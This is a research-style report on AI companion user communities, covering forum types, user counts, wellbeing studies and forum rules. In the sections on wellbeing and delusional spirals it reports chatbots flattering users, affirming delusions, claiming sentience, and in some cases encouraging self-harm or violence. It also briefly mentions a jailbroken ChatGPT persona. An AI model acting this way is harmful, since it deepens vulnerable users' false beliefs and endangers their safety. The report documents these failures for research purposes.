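# Online communities of AI companion users and their role in safety outcomes

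## AI companions and the forums where their users meet

An AI companion is a chatbot that a user treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Some people download a product made for this purpose. Others start by using an assistant for emails or recipes and months later find themselves telling it about their day and missing it when the service is down. Since the late 2010s, many of these users have gathered in forums, mostly on Reddit and Chinese social media, where they introduce their companions, swap configuration tips, console one another and organise when a company changes a product.

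Researchers read these forums to learn whether AI companions make users dependent, lead them to withdraw from friends, cause them to lose touch with reality or relieve their loneliness. Developers could also read the forums for early signs of harm, or consult members before making decisions that affect them. How far developers can rely on either approach depends on which users take part in the forums and which are missing.

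### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

Some researchers define AI companions by what a company sells. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes them as chatbots that hold personal conversations, take the form of a customised, partner-like avatar and are marketed with promises of friendship, emotional support or romance. This definition fits apps such as Replika, made by the software company Luka, and Character.AI, where users create fictional characters and talk to them. It excludes general-purpose chatbots that companies sell as assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

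A definition of AI companions that excluded general-purpose assistants would miss much of the phenomenon. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examined popular posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. It found relationships with ChatGPT or other OpenAI systems in 36.7% of them, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, includes general-purpose assistants because people so often use them as companions. This report also defines AI companions by how people use them, which is the better test.

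Practical use of AI can turn into companionship, as it did for Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts whom Tait (2026) interviewed for *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*. In 2023 she was using AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she and "Theodore", her customised version of Claude, had declared their love. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait.

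### How a chatbot becomes a character

Both sorts of product run on a language model, a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns text into a plausible continuation. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the service assembles a new text for the model to continue. This text usually starts with the developer's standing instructions, which the user doesn't see. Next come the user's custom instructions, a saved profile of how the chatbot should behave, and the chatbot's memory, which consists of notes or passages the service has kept from earlier conversations. The current conversation comes last, and the model's continuation of it is the companion's reply.

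Because the model receives the profile and the notes each time it replies, the companion keeps the same name, running jokes and shared past. To the user, it feels like one continuous person.

Companion apps provide much of a companion's character. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 Chinese users in intimate relationships with chatbots for *The AI Amplifier Effect*. They distinguish personas designed by platforms from those that users configure, including the voice, the picture and how the AI addresses them. Users of general-purpose chatbots do more of this work themselves. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI advises others to have the chatbot describe its own style, save the description and paste it back into the custom instructions whenever the replies drift. The member calls it "voice DNA". Rob, a forum moderator whom Tait also interviewed, wrote his own platform, which runs his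 companion on several models at once.

All of this is text, however, and a different model will continue it differently. A model update is a developer's change to the model behind a product, or to the instructions and filters around it. A user who has changed nothing may still find the character colder, wordier or unwilling to flirt. The two most important updates in the history of these communities were Luka's removal of erotic roleplay from Replika in February 2023 and OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. The change to GPT-5 reportedly made the chatbot less warm and less sycophantic (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*).

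Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them regardless of the merits of what they say. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 poll of Americans who use chatbots for personal or social purposes, found that 35% said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much. Developers have good reason to reduce sycophancy, because a chatbot that endorses everything will also endorse delusions. But someone who has built a companion on the model may feel that their partner has become cold after the change.

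### Five kinds of community

Most of the English-language communities that researchers have studied are on Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". People post under pseudonyms. Moderators, who are usually volunteers, write a subreddit's rules, remove posts and ban members. A few subreddits belong to companies. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) left r/ReplikaOfficial out of an analysis because it consists largely of announcements and supervised support threads.

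**Product forums** are for users of a single app. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that r/replika had more than 82,000 members in December 2025 and call it the largest subreddit devoted to companion chatbots. r/CharacterAI is larger, with well over a million members, but much of the discussion there concerns role-play and fiction. Users of one app may also split into several forums. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) searched subreddits for posts about teenagers' overreliance, and at least eleven of those subreddits had "Replika" in the name. Names such as r/CharacterAIrunaways and r/CharacterAI_No_Filter reflect disputes over a company's policy.

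**Relationship forums** accept users of any product. The best known, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, had about 1,000 members in April 2025 and over 5,300 in July, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. By September it had passed 27,000. Despite its name, the forum welcomes companions of any gender. Critics also find it hard to join. A writer for the Institute for Family Studies did not get through the vetting and found many posts locked to everyone except approved members.

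**Recovery forums**, such as r/Character_AI_Recovery, serve people who are trying to stop. Elsewhere on Reddit, 36 posts in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), or 11% of the sample, asked how to quit. Members also compare methods. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) includes 28 Reddit entries that judged attempts simply to break the habit, of which 13 called them helpful and 15 did not.

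**Protest networks** form to oppose a company's decision and spread across several platforms, often under a hashtag. For example, users who opposed the loss of GPT-4o used #keep4o. These networks have no membership lists, so estimates of their size are largely guesswork.

**Support groups for people who say a chatbot harmed them** include the Human Line Project, which the Canadian Etienne Brisson started in 2025. It draws people who have come out of delusional episodes, and their relatives. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* attributes such episodes to chatbots that encourage grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis of delusional users' chats in which the chatbots frequently reinforced the false beliefs.

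One person can belong to several of these groups, at once or in turn. The groups can want opposite things from a developer, since a protest network may campaign to bring back the same traits that a support group blames.

### Communities in Chinese

Chinese has a word for the practice, 人机恋, or human-machine love. Chen (2021) reported that thousands of young women were discussing virtual boyfriends on forums for XiaoIce, a chatbot that began at Microsoft, and trading tips for reaching its highest "intimacy" level. Sixth Tone describes the "Human-Machine Love" group as the largest gathering of Replika users on Douban, a social platform similar to Reddit. The group had 9,580 members in October 2023, when Huang, Zou and Huang finished collecting its posts for *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark* (2025).

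The community on rednote (Xiaohongshu), a lifestyle platform with a mostly young and female user base, is larger and looser, organized around hashtags instead of a single group with restricted membership. Pang and colleagues cite more than 670,000 Chinese social media posts on human-AI love. They describe the rednote community as a source of both peer support and practical help, where members exchange prompt guides, compare persona settings and try to work out together how an update has changed their partners. The interviewees mostly used ChatGPT and Chinese apps such as Xingye, Doubao and Maoxiang.

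Chinese companion apps have closed often enough that their users coined a term for someone whose AI partner died when the provider suspended the service. Zhang and Lu translate it as "cyber widow" in *China's AI Boyfriends*.

### Main events, 2017 to 2026

- **2017:** Luka launches Replika, reportedly as a "digital monument" to a dead friend of its co-founder, Eugenia Kuyda.
- **2020:** Users found the "Human-Machine Love" group on Douban, according to Sixth Tone.
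- **October 2022:** The Chinese company MiniMax releases Glow, a companion app that gains almost five million users in four months.
- **February 2023:** Luka removes erotic roleplay from Replika.
- **March 2023:** Glow disappears from China's app stores.
- **Early 2024:** Lisa Li's videos about dating "DAN", a jailbroken ChatGPT, pass ten million views and draw a community together on rednote.
- **April 2024:** AlienChat, another Chinese companion app, shuts down suddenly, and its users mourn in public.
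- **August 2024:** r/MyBoyfriendIsAI opens, according to the blogger metmerthe (2025), in *r/MyBoyfriendIsAI*; Pataranutaporn and colleagues give December.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI introduces GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users attached to GPT-4o object.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT.
- **15 July 2026:** New Chinese rules on emotional manipulation and overreliance take effect; ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are among the companies closing companion services, as Fu (2026) reports in *'I still miss him'*.
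- **September 2026:** A study of grief after the Replika and GPT-5 updates appears in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*.

### Members, posters and everyone else

A subreddit's member count shows how many accounts have joined, but little about who takes part. Anyone can read a public forum without joining, and people who lose interest seldom leave. Yuan and colleagues collected 47,923 posts by 10,643 authors on r/replika from January 2023 to February 2025. That number of authors equals about an eighth of the subreddit's membership in December 2025, though the comparison is rough because some of them will have left by then. Only 3,451 had used a phrase such as "my Replika", which the researchers treated as the sign of an active user. For r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026), in *Gendered Pathways in AI Companionship*, could reconstruct the histories of just over 3,000 highly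 engaged users. Commenting is more common than posting, at least on Xiaohongshu, where *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025) gathered 60,925 comments on 1,766 posts about AI romance.

Some people use chatbots for personal matters but never visit a forum, and estimates of their number vary widely with the question asked. In the Elon poll, 27% of American adults who use the internet counted as "AI companion users", a figure that newspapers have repeated. Respondents qualified if they had used AI in the past six months for any one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. In the full tables, which Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title, 66% of the group had used AI for entertainment, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% called it just a tool, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidant. That 17%, a little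 under 5% of adult internet users, comes closest to the meaning of "companion" used here. A blunter question in the same survey, whether the respondent considers AI a friend, would give an estimate of about 8%.

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, found a similar number by asking people directly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, about half of whom used chatbots. In the same survey, 10% of adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7% (Pew, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). In a July 2025 AP-NORC poll reported by Cheddar, just under two in ten adults said they had used AI for companionship. Use is unlikely to have fallen that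 far in seven months, so differences in wording and method probably explain most of the gap.

Even the lowest of these figures, 4% of American adults, is more than ten million people. That is roughly 400 for every member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose members need not be American. Only r/CharacterAI has a membership anywhere near that size. There is also little reason to think that forum members resemble other users. In the Elon poll, 36% said they would not miss talking to AI about personal matters at all, and 24% said they would miss it a lot; the first group has little reason to join a forum about it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who led the study of grief after updates, told Boles that Reddit's users select themselves and are more likely to be heavy users. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the people a researcher can observe differ from the people the conclusion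 is about.

### Where a companion community stops

A companion community is an online group whose members meet because they have, had or are trying to leave an AI companion. r/replika clearly fits this definition, but r/ChatGPT is harder to classify. It is a general forum where people discuss prompts, prices and bugs, but some of them also grieved there in August 2025. De Freitas and colleagues compared posts from subreddits devoted to Replika and to ChatGPT in the 30 days before and after each product's update. Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", though the shift in mood was stronger among Replika's users.

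r/ChatGPT is outside the definition because most members did not join for a companion. But the mourners among them have the same attachment as members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and may never join a dedicated forum. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* drew material on teenagers' overreliance from 545 posts on r/ChatGPT, more than from any other subreddit on its list except r/CharacterAI.

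Companion forums also cover a mix of topics. Fabes had three language models code 5,504 posts from eight companion communities, which he had found with search terms such as "soulmate" and "my AI". Even with terms that favoured talk of attachment, only about 45% of the posts concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot. That figure is approximate because all three models agreed on whose bot was at issue in only about 60% of posts. Posts about bots in general were most often technical, and 85% of them contained no emotional language from the writer. *Technically Love* (2026) looked only at Reddit posts about romance with AI, but still found large clusters of posts about how the bots work, filters and unwelcome updates.

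Support groups also fit the definition poorly, because some members may not be companion users. Someone whose chatbot encouraged a false belief about physics may never have thought of it as a friend, and a worried parent in the same group may never have used the chatbot at all.

Classifying forums by their purpose is a workable way to count communities but a poor way to find harm, which is better done by looking at individual posts or threads. A developer who watched only the companion forums would have missed the grief on r/ChatGPT, and one who treated every member of r/ChatGPT as a companion user would have included people who came for help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

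## What is known about the wellbeing of community members

Research on whether AI companions harm users mostly looks for five safety outcomes. Emotional dependence is reliance on a companion that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other parts of life, so daily use alone does not count. Isolation is a loss of contact with other people. It often comes with loneliness, the painful feeling of lacking company, though either can occur without the other. A delusion is a belief held firmly despite contrary evidence. Self-harm here includes suicidal thoughts as well as acts. Acute distress is a sudden, severe reaction, such as the grief many users described after a model update.

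Wellbeing includes how satisfied people are with their lives and how they feel on most days. An AI companion could improve someone's mood while making them more dependent on it.

Each research method is better suited to some of these outcomes than others. Forum posts can reveal what kinds of experience members have, but they are not a reliable way to estimate how common each kind is, because members choose what to share. In a survey, researchers can put the same questions to everyone, including people who never post, but a one-off survey cannot show whether a companion made someone lonely or loneliness led them to the companion. Chat logs show what the chatbot wrote, which matters most for delusion and self-harm, but they reveal little about the rest of the user's life. To learn about causes, researchers have to assign people at random to different conditions, or follow them over time and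 compare them with similar people who did something else.

### What members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI report

Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab collected 1,506 posts that members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote between December 2024 and August 2025. These were only the forum's top-ranked posts, because Reddit's interface for researchers did not provide the rest. A program grouped posts with similar meanings, a language model proposed a name for each group, and the researchers checked the names. The six themes were pictures of couples (19.9% of posts), relationships with ChatGPT in particular (18.3%), dating and romance (17.0%), coping with updates and loss (16.7%), introductions of partners (16.5%) and community support (11.6%).

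To count experiences, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 answer 19 multiple-choice questions about every post, such as which harms the writer mentioned. In 10.2% of posts, the writer had entered the relationship unintentionally, most often while using the chatbot for some practical task. In 6.5%, the writer had set out to find a companion or get emotional help. The rest did not say how the relationship began. Members may have reasons to prefer describing it as unplanned, since people introducing themselves on the forum tend to stress that they were not looking for a partner and are not lonely.

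The classifiers labelled 25.4% of posts as showing a clear net benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% as showing a clear net harm. Writers mentioned reduced loneliness in 12.2% of posts and credited the companion with helping them through a crisis in 4.2%. One member with borderline personality disorder was always scanning for insults when talking to people, which was exhausting. With the companion, they wrote, "my brain is completely still", which left them more energy for human friends. Another member had been steadily cutting down on alcohol for a week and gave the companion much of the credit.

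The most common harm was emotional dependence, which appeared in 9.5% of posts. Confusion about what was real appeared in 4.6%, avoidance of human relationships in 4.3% and suicidal thoughts in 1.7% (about 26 posts). Some members recognised the dependence and accepted it. One described panic "at the mere thought of losing him" and added that they did not care if people called this dependency.

Of all posts, 25.4% described an overall benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% an overall harm, but only 30.7% addressed the overall effect. Among those, about five in six described a benefit and one in ten a harm. That 71.0% of posts reported no harm means only that harm did not come up, since someone sharing an anniversary picture, for example, has no particular reason to mention lost sleep.

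The percentages also count posts rather than people, so a member who wrote ten popular posts counts ten times, and someone who read the forum for a month, felt worse and left does not count at all. Ranking adds further bias, because members' votes help decide which posts come top and the forum exists to support these relationships. Its rules limit what members may discuss, and people who want to quit have separate recovery forums. Only 1.9% of the posts warned others about risks.

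To test the classifiers, the researchers had a second model, GPT-5-nano, label the same posts. On questions with a single answer, the two models' answers correlated at 0.516 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On questions that allowed several answers, the average overlap was 0.506, meaning that about half the labels given to a post by either model were given by both. This much disagreement is unlikely to overturn a gap as wide as 25.4% against 3.0%, but it could easily shift a small figure such as the 4.6% for confusion about reality. The two models can also agree when both misclassify a joke or a piece of role-play.

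De Freitas's point that companion users on Reddit are probably heavier users than most also applies to the evidence on wellbeing. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports a survey of 404 regular users, of whom just 15% used a companion every day and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. Only 12% had come to the apps to cope with loneliness.

The posts can still be useful as evidence of harm. Scientific American described an earlier analysis of user posts about Replika, most of them from before the app had a modern language model. Many users praised the app for easing their loneliness, but one had asked Replika whether they should cut themselves with a razor, and it had told them to. A single post like that, if genuine, is enough to show that a product can fail dangerously, even if the forum is unrepresentative.

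### Replika users before and after their first post

Yuan and colleagues tried to measure change over time without relying on users' own assessments. They collected everything that the 3,451 active users they had identified on r/replika had posted anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after each user's first post or comment in a Replika forum. They then looked for changes in language.

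Such a change means little by itself, since people's lives and moods shift for many reasons, so the researchers used three comparison groups. The first had posted in forums for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the second had posted about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. The third came from r/movies and r/aww, a forum for cute pictures, and had no history of posting about AI assistants. Its members had no first AI post to count from, so the researchers gave each of them an arbitrary date, spread over the calendar in the same way as the Replika users' dates.

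The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on their earlier behaviour, including how often they posted, which words they used and how lonely or depressed they sounded. They compared only people with similar estimates, a step known as matching. This left 1,984 Replika users, between 5,849 and 6,770 people in two of the comparison groups, and 5,657 in the voice-assistant group. If two people wrote in much the same way for a year and only one then appeared in a Replika forum, a later difference between them is more likely to be related to Replika.

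They also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. If lonely-sounding posts rose from 4 to 6 in every 100 among Replika users and from 4 to 5 in the comparison group, the estimate would be an extra 1 in 100. This method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one being gloomier throughout, but not the effect of an event that hit only one group partway through.

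The outcome measures came from programs trained to recognise the vocabulary of Reddit's forums on loneliness, depression and suicide. The table gives the relative difference between Replika users and each matched group in the share of posts whose vocabulary resembled that of these forums.

| Language | Against users of chatbot forums | Against users of voice-assistant forums | Against r/aww and r/movies |
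|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +91% | +106% | +63% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% | +28% | +38% |
| Depression | +6% | −5% (not significant) | +15% |

The difference-in-differences estimates were positive and statistically significant for all three outcomes against all three groups. But they were small, at 0.44% to 0.58% for loneliness, 0.61% to 1.39% for suicidal language and 1.28% to 1.83% for depression. If these are percentage points, which is the natural reading, the result for loneliness is about one extra post in every 200. When few posts sound lonely to begin with, a small absolute difference can be a large relative one. Not every change was for the worse. Replika users wrote more about other people and relationships than any of the comparison groups did, and the results for anxiety were mixed.

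Most of the loneliness gap that Yuan and colleagues found seems to come from the comparison groups sounding less lonely over time, while Replika users stayed about the same. The average change was 0.03 for Replika users, while the comparison groups fell by 0.30 to 0.47. Replika may have kept people lonely who would otherwise have recovered, but matching could produce the same pattern. It selects comparison users who sounded about as lonely in the year before, and some of them may have been only temporarily lonely, whereas people who seek out a companion app may have more lasting loneliness. Suicidal language did rise among Replika users, by 0.12, while it fell in the comparison groups.

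A bigger difficulty is that the study's results combine the effects of using Replika, of joining the community and of whatever prompted the person to start posting. The "treatment" began with a person's first post or comment in a Replika forum, but someone could have used the app for two years before that. The results also include the new posts in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a normal topic. A program that recognises vocabulary may well flag a member for loneliness when they write that Replika has made them less lonely.

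The study's timing may also have affected its results. Yuan and colleagues identified users from r/replika posts beginning in January 2023, and the following month Luka removed erotic roleplay from the app. Many distressed users went to the forums. For anyone who first posted then, the "after" year would begin with grief caused by the company's decision. The arbitrary dates assigned to the r/aww and r/movies group help control for events that affect everybody, but not for one specific to Replika users. The paper mentions the removal in its discussion but does not test whether it affected the results. A simple check would be to repeat the analysis without people who first posted in the weeks after the change. Until someone does this, the study is reasonable evidence that people who start posting about Replika fare worse over the next year than similar Reddit users, but weak evidence that the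 app is the reason.

The team also interviewed 18 American users of companion apps, recruited largely from Reddit and Facebook groups. Most had started out of curiosity or during a lonely period. As they grew closer to the companion, they gave it a personality and confided in it more, and some came to dread losing it. One man, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, found it helpful to rehearse them with a chatbot character who resembled her. Another, who was isolated, said the chatbot advised him to look for more people, "but then there was no one with me". Several met disapproval when they told others about the companion. The interviews suggest how a companion could ease or deepen loneliness, but 18 people are too few to show which is more common. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the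 researchers, said that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us."

### Character.AI users outside the forums

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a Stanford-led survey of 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rather than through forums. Participants rated six statements about their wellbeing, such as "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely", and 237 of them also donated their chat histories, a total of 464,687 messages.

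Only 11.8% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe the relationship in a few words. This fits the accounts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI of relationships that users had not planned, and the respondents were not writing for a forum audience they might want to impress.

People who named companionship as their main use had lower wellbeing than other users (standardised coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap is substantial, at about half the typical spread between one person and another. It was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively and those who readily confided in them. For users as a whole, however, more intensive use went with *higher* wellbeing. One reason may be how the researchers measured intensity. According to the supplement to the journal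 article, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, only one of the seven questions was about hours per day. Others were about whether people were proud to tell others about their use and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared, so a high score partly reflects enthusiasm.

The donated chats look more intimate than the survey answers. Zhang and colleagues' software detected emotional and social support in 80.3% of sessions and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. But Character.AI is a platform for fiction, and it is hard for software to distinguish a user's feelings from a character's. In one sample session in the supplement, filed under emotional support, a user asks a wise being for the strength to carry on their legacy in an ongoing conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy story than a real request for support. Donors also had lower wellbeing than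 people who kept their chats private, and confided in chatbots more. Selection bias therefore affects studies of chat logs as well as forums, and the team adjusted for it statistically.

The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show that using chatbots for companionship made anyone unhappy. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use them this way, and loneliness could explain both the use and the low wellbeing. Diyi Yang, who led the research, made a stronger claim in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The article singles out users with small social networks. In the paper, these people had lower wellbeing, but the researchers found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship strengthened or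 weakened that link.

A study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months offers better evidence on whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or results from it. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots and that this use may then make them lonelier. If both are true, each side is partly right about the cause, and a survey would find lonely companion users whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

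### Delusional spirals

Surveys and word counts are poorly suited to studying delusions, because people who hold a delusion do not usually describe it as one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs to study delusional spirals, which are long exchanges in which a user's false belief grows as the chatbot affirms and elaborates it. The logs came from 19 people and contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many of the participants came through the Human Line Project's support group, while others answered a public appeal or came through journalists. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

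About half the logs involved a supposed scientific discovery, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was conscious. The team defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label every message in the logs. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. All 19 users expressed a bond of friendship with the chatbot, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in return, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

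Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message as after other messages. This might mean that romance keeps people talking, or that people who are already absorbed in a conversation become romantic. The researchers say they cannot tell which from their data.

Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time, although one passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging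 with the chatbot.

These figures don't measure how often spirals occur, because all the participants had reported harm or had a relative who did, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no signs of delusion. There was also no comparison group of contented users, whose chatbots may flatter them and profess love just as often. Some labels were unreliable. The model's agreement with human readers on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was barely better than chance. The logs do show that a chatbot can keep feeding a delusion across thousands of messages, and that it can respond to a suicidal user in a way that makes things worse. A forum post by the same user might have described only the exciting discovery they thought they had made.

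### Developers' estimates

Developers can analyse conversations across their whole service, including those of people who would never join a forum or answer a survey. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Moore and colleagues cite a much broader estimate from Anthropic that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people come for emotional support, advice or companionship. This is a share of conversations, not users, and it includes conversations that helped people.

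OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15% is far lower than the 9.5% of posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI that described dependence, but the two figures are compatible. The forum figure comes from people who have an AI companion and chose to write about it, while most people who use ChatGPT in a given week have no companion there. A weekly estimate also misses anyone whose crisis came in a different week.

Rare conditions are hard to count automatically. Of the 133 messages that Moore and colleagues' model flagged as violent thoughts, human readers confirmed only 82. False alarms make up a larger share of flags as the condition gets rarer. If 0.15% of users are in crisis and a system wrongly flags 0.15% of the others, about half of the people it flags will not be in crisis. The system will also miss users who speak in euphemisms. Moore and colleagues therefore recommend treating proportions estimated this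 way with caution, and they ask companies to open their methods and share anonymised cases with outside researchers.

### How happy posts and worse outcomes can both be accurate

A woman under 25 whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed said that Replika had taught her to stop rushing into decisions and had changed her for the better. She also said that she no longer saw the need for friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." When she tried to put human connection first, she usually ended up alone in bed, chatting with the app. If she had posted about her decisions, a classifier would probably have recorded a net benefit. That would have been accurate, but so would a finding of growing loneliness, which a program might have recorded by scanning everything she wrote over the same year.

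Members' accounts can differ from research findings partly because comfort arrives within seconds of sending a message, while friendships fade over months, and few people would connect the two in a post about last night's conversation. Members also compare their lives with how they were before, or with how they would be with nobody to talk to, whereas Yuan and colleagues compare Replika users with similar people who never posted about the app. A member can therefore be doing better than in their worst month but still worse than a similar person who never posted.

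The studies also sample different people. Contented users stay on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and get upvotes, while those in Moore and colleagues' logs went to a support group. Language is also an imperfect measure of wellbeing. A person who finally writes about suicidal thoughts they have hidden for years will raise the count of suicidal language, even if telling someone helped them.

Secrecy may cause some of the harm that researchers attribute to the companion. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, unable to mention the relationship to family, friends or colleagues, wrote that "it makes me feel distant from my own life at times". The forum may be a relief for this person but give someone else one more reason to stay home. None of these studies can separate the effect of the forum from that of the companion. Researchers would have to follow new users from before their first conversation and compare those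 who join a community with those who use the same product without joining one.

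## The rules communities set for themselves

A companion community's effect on its members depends partly on what they are allowed to say there. A forum's moderators publish and enforce its written rules. Informal norms are expectations that members pick up from how others react. Platform policies come from the company that hosts the forum and apply to every community on the site, as Reddit's ban on harassment does.

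Written rules are easy to study because moderators post them, but researchers have to infer informal norms. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) examined both in five Reddit forums on recovery from opioid use. They collected 42 written rules, then took ten posts from each forum and compared a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one, asking what members might have liked or disliked. Votes are an imperfect guide to norms because a low score doesn't show why members disliked a reply.

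*Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes Rules Hub, an optional Reddit tool that uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rule. Reddit's older tool, Automod, looks for particular words and patterns. Moderators choose whether Rules Hub flags suspect posts for review or removes them automatically. Reddit tested it in over 700 communities and planned a wider release for later in 2026.

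### The rules of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

Pataranutaporn and colleagues described the forum's rules as they stood in about September 2025. The moderators themselves explained the purpose of the sentience rule. The other purposes in this table are inferences from what the rules do.

| Rule | Purpose | Effect on what an outside researcher can see |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted posting | Keeps out mockery and spam | Critics and unapproved newcomers are missing |
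| Adults only | Keeps minors away from romantic and sexual material | Teenagers are missing, or hide their age |
| No companions depicted as minors | Prevents sexualised depictions of children | Any members with such companions stay silent about them |
| No debate about AI sentience | Keeps discussion on relationships | Members' beliefs about consciousness are hard to count |
| Posts at least 95% human-written, except in set threads | Keeps the forum a place where people talk to people | Little of what the chatbots wrote appears |
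| Content warnings on sensitive material | Lets readers avoid it | Posts are easier to find, but may get fewer readers and votes |
| Report a problem post instead of confronting its author | Stops arguments from spreading | Disagreement moves to the moderators' private queue |

Other rules protect members' privacy, forbid clickbait and political discussion, and require posts to be about AI relationships.

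At least two of the rules in the table were still in force in late 2025. *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it* (2025), an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Justice, quotes the forum's October description, which called it "a restricted community" and drew attention to Rule 8, the sentience ban. Between October and December, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) surveyed members of several companion communities for *Large Language Lovers*. They had planned to ask how human-like people found their companions, but removed those questions from the versions for r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/AIRelationships because of concerns about implying that AI is conscious. The sentience boundary therefore also limited what outsiders could ask. Lee and colleagues put the forum's membership at over 75,000, nearly three times the September 2025 figure, and the moderators may have changed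 other rules as it grew.

The adults-only rule excludes teenagers, who matter a great deal for safety. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* searched 260 subreddits for accounts of teenagers' overreliance and found usable quotations in 59 of them. A study confined to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI would have missed most of this material. The forum's moderators have disagreed about age. Ayrin told CBS that people should be at least 26 to have an AI companion, while Chris told ACS that understanding the technology matters more than age.

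### Why the forum bans talk of sentience

According to Chris, some early members claimed that their companions were sentient (able to feel) or conscious, or even had "telepathic abilities". The forum's description says that members voted for Rule 8, which restricts such talk. The moderators' published reason for the rule is that such talk "tends to derail what the community is about". Chris gave ACS a reason closer to safety, saying that the forum sticks to "observable reality" and that "ruining the magic" is crucial for a user's mental health.

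Rule 8 covers posts by members and by their AI. The Justice takes the inclusion of AI posts as a sign that the group thinks chatbots have agency. A simpler explanation is that it stops members from getting around the rule by pasting in a chatbot's declaration of consciousness. The newspaper also argues that the ban creates an echo chamber. This argument has some merit, because members may break the rule by arguing either that chatbots have feelings or that they don't.

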